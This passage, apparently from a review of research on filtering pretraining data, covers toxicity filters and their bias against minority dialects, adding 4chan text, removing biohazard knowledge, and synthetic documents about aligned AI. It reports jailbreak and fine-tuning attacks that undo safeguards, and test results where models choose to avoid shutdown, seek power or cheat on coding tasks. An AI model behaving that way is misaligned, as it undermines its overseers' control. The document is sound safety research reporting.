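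That smaller model had a loss of 2.55 on the least toxic documents and 2.91 on the most toxic, compared with 2.47 and 3.52 for the strictly filtered model. Their average losses are roughly the same, so an average over the whole corpus would not show that the filtered model predicts toxic text much worse and clean text slightly better.

Even the strictest filter left the model with much of its ability to predict and write toxic text. A loss of 3.52 nats means the model typically gave the correct token in a toxic document a probability of about 1 in 34, compared with 1 in 14 without filtering and 1 in 32,000 for a uniform guess. It had trained on no document that scored above 0.05, yet it wrote something toxic for 41 per cent of the toxic prompts. Some toxic text may have scored low enough to pass the filter. But much of what a model needs to predict an abusive page, such as grammar, subject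 matter and the way people argue, is also in harmless pages.

### Text by and about minorities

A filter that relies on a classifier repeats the classifier's errors. Perspective tends to give high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that mention minorities, so filtering by its scores removes some of the text from which a model would learn to write about them.

Welbl and colleagues measured how filtering the training text changed a model's loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about people of different ethnic backgrounds. The model trained on unfiltered text had almost the same loss on sentences about female and male actors, 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for women. It also raised the loss more on text about minorities than on text about European Americans. The increase was largest on text about Hispanic Americans, which the model trained on unfiltered text had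 predicted best.

The same pattern appeared in tweets, where filtering widened an existing gap between dialects. Before filtering, loss was much higher on tweets in African American English (5.53) than on tweets in what the dataset calls White-Aligned English (4.77), probably because African American English makes up only 0.07 per cent of C4's documents.

The classifier's bias also distorts the evaluation of the filtered model. When the strictly filtered model continued RealToxicityPrompts, 30.2 per cent of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the high-scoring output from strongly detoxified models to be non-toxic. After filtering, Perspective still flagged output as toxic more often for tweet prompts in African American English (22 per cent) than for other tweet prompts (14 per cent), but human raters found similar levels of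 toxicity for the two groups.

A small change in loss does not rule out serious bias, as Welbl and colleagues prove for a filter that acts on a model's output. Suppose the filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε. It can then make a text at most 1/ε times less likely, so the loss on a document of n tokens rises by at most

(1/n) log 1/ε

per token. If ε is 0.01 and the document has 100 tokens, this is 0.046 nats. A filter could therefore make every text about women up to a hundred times rarer and hardly change the loss on such text. Welbl and colleagues warn that similar concerns apply to training-set filtering, so a large gap in loss can demonstrate bias but a small one cannot exclude it.

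### The case for keeping some toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, question whether toxicity filtering helps when models will also be post-trained. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse, so that it made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the corpus. Every model had the same amount of clean text from C4, and they trained each version twice.

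Their explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts share dimensions. If toxicity is rare in training, its direction in the network's activations may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing toxicity then damages those concepts too. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature overlapped less with the others as its share of the training data increased. Simple classifiers also recognized toxic text more accurately from the activations of language models trained with 25 per cent 4chan data than from those of models trained on C4 alone.

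Li and colleagues then steered the models by shifting the activity of 30 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, away from toxicity. They measured the output's average Perspective score, on a scale of 0 to 100, for RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, a set of texts about demographic groups. They measured loss on OpenWebText.

| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Log loss |
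|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model, as expected if models reproduce their training text faithfully. At every steering strength, it was less toxic than the C4 model. However, the same steering sometimes raises its log loss more, so comparing results at similar losses is fairer. The 4chan model with weak steering had lower toxicity on both tests, and a lower loss, than the C4 model with medium steering. At a loss of about 2.85 to 2.88, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly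 more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Its advantage is therefore clearest with mild steering.

The benefit also depended on the kind of post-training. With direct preference optimization, raising the share of 4chan text from zero to 10 per cent reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 29.7 to 13.0. With supervised fine-tuning, toxicity fell only from 28.0 to 25.8. Toxicity under steering was lowest at about 10 per cent 4chan and rose beyond that. Li and colleagues do not recommend 10 per cent in general, since the best amount may differ for larger models and corpora.

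Without steering, automatically optimized prompts designed to get harmful answers succeeded on 80 per cent of 200 requests for the C4 model and 82 per cent for the 4chan model. With strong steering, they succeeded on 46 per cent for the C4 model and 38.5 per cent for the 4chan model. That gap of 15 requests could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that toxic pretraining makes a model harder to attack.

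The result from Welbl and colleagues is consistent with the main finding. Their strictly filtered model was slightly worse at representing toxicity than their unfiltered model. A toxicity classifier that read the filtered model's activations scored 0.73 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.78 for the unfiltered model.

Li and colleagues also tested two labelling methods, one that added each text's numerical toxicity score and one that added a sentence stating whether the post was toxic. With a non-toxic label in the prompt, toxicity on ToxiGen was 22.0 and 19.0, about half that of the C4 model. On RealToxicityPrompts it was 28.3 and 30.1, only slightly below the unlabelled model's 31.2. The labels also raised the loss on web text by more than 0.1 nats, which Li and colleagues attribute to the artificial strings in the training data.

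### Removing text about biological hazards

Filtering may affect hazardous technical knowledge differently. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering can keep a model ignorant of biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

The filter used a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. It flagged any document containing at least two of these terms. The stronger version removed every flagged document, or 8.42 per cent of the main corpus and 9.36 per cent of the text for the final stage of training. The weaker version removed only 4.96 per cent of the final-stage text, because it added a second classifier there that approved nearly half of the flagged documents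 as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless knowledge related to weapons, rather than on real weapons. Some of the questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer by itself, without showing it the options together.

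The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the biology test. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but somewhat higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a network's activity on harmful text. Lower scores were the goal, so circuit breaking did better on this version. Filtering caused no measurable loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension outside biology.

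In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, the main advantage of filtering was that it was hard to undo. When they trained the finished models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, the protection lasted for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats.

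This fits the previous section's account of post-training. A small change is enough to make a model release a fact it has learned to withhold, but if the model never learned the fact, an attacker must supply it. The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06 per cent of the original training text, though, and the attack took about 17 hours on two specialized chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect collecting good documents to be harder, and note that WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

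O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the model false facts about biological threats, hoping to make it even harder to retrain. They had a language model rewrite the scientific documents behind the word list with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This had no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and often increased the filtered models' scores on the biological questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and that errors invented separately for each document did not teach them a coherent false belief.

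### Toxic language and hazardous knowledge

Li and colleagues conclude that developers should not assume that removing bad text produces a better model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend removal as a safeguard, but suggest that both positions can be right, because toxicity is a tendency and does not require precise knowledge, whereas a laboratory technique consists of specific facts that appear in a small number of documents.

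The distinction fits the earlier point that ordinary text teaches a model the tone of harmful text better than its technical content. Welbl and colleagues' model could still write abuse even after they applied their strictest filter. But when O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about biological threats, their models scored at about chance level on the harder questions.

The two kinds of text also differ in what a model must learn from them for a defense to work. A model can't be steered away from insults unless it represents the difference between an insult and blunt but fair criticism. To refuse a question about a dangerous virus, it must recognize the subject but need not have learned the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking still worked on their filtered models, and that the combination resisted some attacks better than filtering alone. So post-training could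 still act on the subject after this knowledge had been removed.

An attacker can replace some kinds of filtered text more easily than others. Anyone can write a few insulting examples for a prompt or a fine-tuning dataset, but few people can write a reliable guide to modifying a pathogen. Maini and colleagues released models trained on text filtered for general harmfulness. O'Brien and colleagues attacked variants of these models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Prompts with a few examples also got past the filtered models' defences.

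No experiment here directly compares removing toxic text with removing hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to quiz questions, while Li and colleagues measured the tone of continuations, and their models differed in size and training corpus. A proper comparison would remove toxic text from one copy of a corpus, hazardous knowledge from another and both from a third, then apply the same post-training and attacks to all the models. It would also need a version with the few per cent of toxic text that ordinary web corpora contain. The 4chan experiment used C4 as its baseline, and filtering with a word list had already removed many offensive pages from C4, so the experiment tested adding concentrated abuse to a fairly clean corpus.

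Filtering can change a model's tendencies, and it clearly reduced toxic output in Welbl and colleagues' experiments. The disagreement is about whether removing toxic text from the pretraining data makes a model better after post-training. Li and colleagues' results support keeping some of it, though they come from small models.

### Rewriting harmful pages and adding refusals

Developers can also keep the information in a harmful page but present it differently. Maini and colleagues combine several such methods with filtering to train a family of models called SafeLM. They use a language model to rewrite potentially harmful pages, adding context and warnings to the dangerous material. For pages with risk scores of 4 or 5 out of 5, they generate conversations in which one speaker asks for the harmful content and the other declines. They also add educational texts about morality and mark unsafe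 text with a harmfulness tag, which the model can use to distinguish it from other text.

Base models already learn to refuse from chatbot conversations on the web, and the generated conversations are meant to strengthen that pattern. They add contexts in which a refusal is the most probable continuation of a harmful request, so a model with low log loss on the altered corpus will refuse more often, at least when a request resembles those in the added conversations. O'Brien and colleagues found that variants of Maini's filtered models resisted fine-tuning only weakly, which suggests that later training can still change this tendency.

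### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories and discussions about AI in a model's training corpus affect how it behaves as an AI assistant. They changed only the text about AI in the corpus. They call behaviour misaligned if the model pursues aims such as avoiding shutdown or gaining power against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

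In one study, researchers pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. The first version used the unaltered corpus. For the second, they removed documents that discussed AI or mentioned malevolent machines, which made up about 9 per cent of the main corpus. For the other two, they kept the full corpus and added synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision. These additions amounted to about 1 per cent, and the AI chose the misaligned action in one version's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

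Each test question described a scenario and offered the model one aligned and one misaligned action. Tice and colleagues based the added documents on 2,671 questions from articles and held back another 1,503 from a textbook to see whether the effect extended to questions not used for the documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
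|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Adding bad examples had only a small effect, and none on the textbook questions. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the scores of 45 and 51 per cent may partly reflect confusion, though the score of 9 per cent is harder to explain by guessing.

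Changing 1 per cent of the corpus can matter so much because log loss sets a separate target in each context, and stories about an AI in a dilemma are rare. Suppose such situations provided one token in 1,000 of the original corpus, and the AI behaved badly in 45 per cent of them. Adding ten times as much text in which it always behaves well would reduce the share of bad behaviour in these situations to 4.1 per cent, and the added text would make up only about 1 per cent of the new corpus. Average loss barely constrains how a model handles rare harmful text, and a low average is just as easy to reach after a developer has changed what is typical in a rare context.

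Part of the effect survived post-training. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unaltered model made the misaligned choice 34 per cent of the time after post-training, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on aligned examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned examples also did better than the unaltered one after post-training, a result similar to that of the 4chan experiment. The models trained on aligned examples had somewhat lower general ability. Average accuracy on seven tests was 49 per cent for the unaltered model, 45 per cent with aligned examples throughout pretraining, and 47 per cent with aligned examples only near the end.

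Adding aligned examples late in training is practical because a developer doesn't have to start again. When half a billion tokens of these examples were added in the last 1 per cent of base-model training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time after post-training, close to the 13.2 per cent when examples were spread throughout base-model training.

### OpenAI's test on a larger model

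OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of aligned examples, another on the same amount of misaligned examples, and a third on neither. OpenAI then trained all three on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but no safety training, which could have hidden the effect.

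On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and all three scored better than the original models. The order did not hold on tests less closely related to the documents. In seven chat evaluations, on topics including deception, harmful advice and blackmail, the two models with extra training usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On one benchmark, the model trained on misaligned examples behaved better than the one trained on aligned examples.

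OpenAI found no significant difference between the models on average when they worked as agents, for instance on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Further reinforcement learning had more influence than the added documents. OpenAI suggests that text about AI misconduct of either kind may make the subject more prominent to a model and so help it learn good behaviour faster, but has not tested this explanation.

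These results limit Tice and colleagues' conclusion more than they contradict it. Both teams found an effect on questions that resemble the added text. A film summary about an honest AI changes what a faithful model predicts in film summaries and similar passages. It might also change how the model behaves when fixing code, but that depends on how the network generalizes, which can't be determined from low loss on the summaries. OpenAI tried only one dataset and added it at only one point in training. More text, earlier exposure or examples closer to the model's actual work might have had a broader effect.

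### What filtering leaves behind

Every filter misses some text. When GPT-4 Omni classified web pages, it found 79 per cent of the toxic ones. If a filter with the same detection rate were applied to a corpus the size of Olmo 3's in which 4 per cent of tokens were toxic, about 50 billion toxic tokens would remain, which is a large amount of training material but less than 1 per cent of the filtered corpus.

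For hazardous knowledge, a single missed document might matter more, because one accurate description can contain a whole procedure. O'Brien and colleagues therefore preferred to remove too much. This also removes legitimate science, and that loss could affect a model in ways that standard tests do not detect. A developer who wants a model to help with vaccine research may not accept it.

A filtered model might also infer dangerous knowledge from harmless material. General biology, chemistry and laboratory methods remain in the corpus, and a sufficiently capable model could combine them as a scientist does. The experiments above do not test this, because O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that mostly required recall, and their models were too small and too lightly trained to do much original reasoning. Their result may therefore not hold for a model that can reason through a research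 problem over many steps.

A filtered model can also get missing information from its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific abstracts and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still understand biology texts. Circuit breaking blocked many of these answers, but no combination of defences held when a model was both fine-tuned and given the text. A model with web search could find such texts itself, although a user with the same search engine often could too.

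O'Brien and colleagues see a possible use for this weakness. A company that keeps its model's weights private could train the model without hazardous knowledge and connect it to a restricted library only when a trusted researcher is using it. If the weights are public, the company can't control which documents people put into the prompt.

### What developers disclose about filtering

In 2025, several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements and found that none of the developers gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, by what method, or how they had checked the result.

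*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the developers of the Beam language model removed duplicates, sexual and other unsuitable content, and sensitive personal information from their corpus. It gives no percentages or error rates for these steps. It adds that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which suggests that the existing filters do not look for subjects such as weapons separately.

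The Allen Institute for AI has been more open. For an earlier corpus, it trained models with 1.2 billion weights on web text after removing sentences that its classifiers rated as hateful or sexual. A lenient threshold removed roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the text and a strict one about 30 to 35 per cent. The strict threshold generally led to better results on standard tests, whereas heavy filtering had damaged the model of Welbl and colleagues. The institute still chose the lenient threshold because its other filters had already removed so much text that the strict one would have left too little for training.

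Unless a developer discloses how it filtered its pretraining text, outsiders cannot tell which distribution the model's low loss refers to. Two companies may both report that they filtered harmful content, even though one removed pornography and the other removed virology papers. A useful disclosure would give the definition of harm, the share of tokens removed, the classifier's error rates on a labelled sample, and the finished model's log loss on the removed text. The last figure would show how well the model still predicts the text its developer wanted to leave out.
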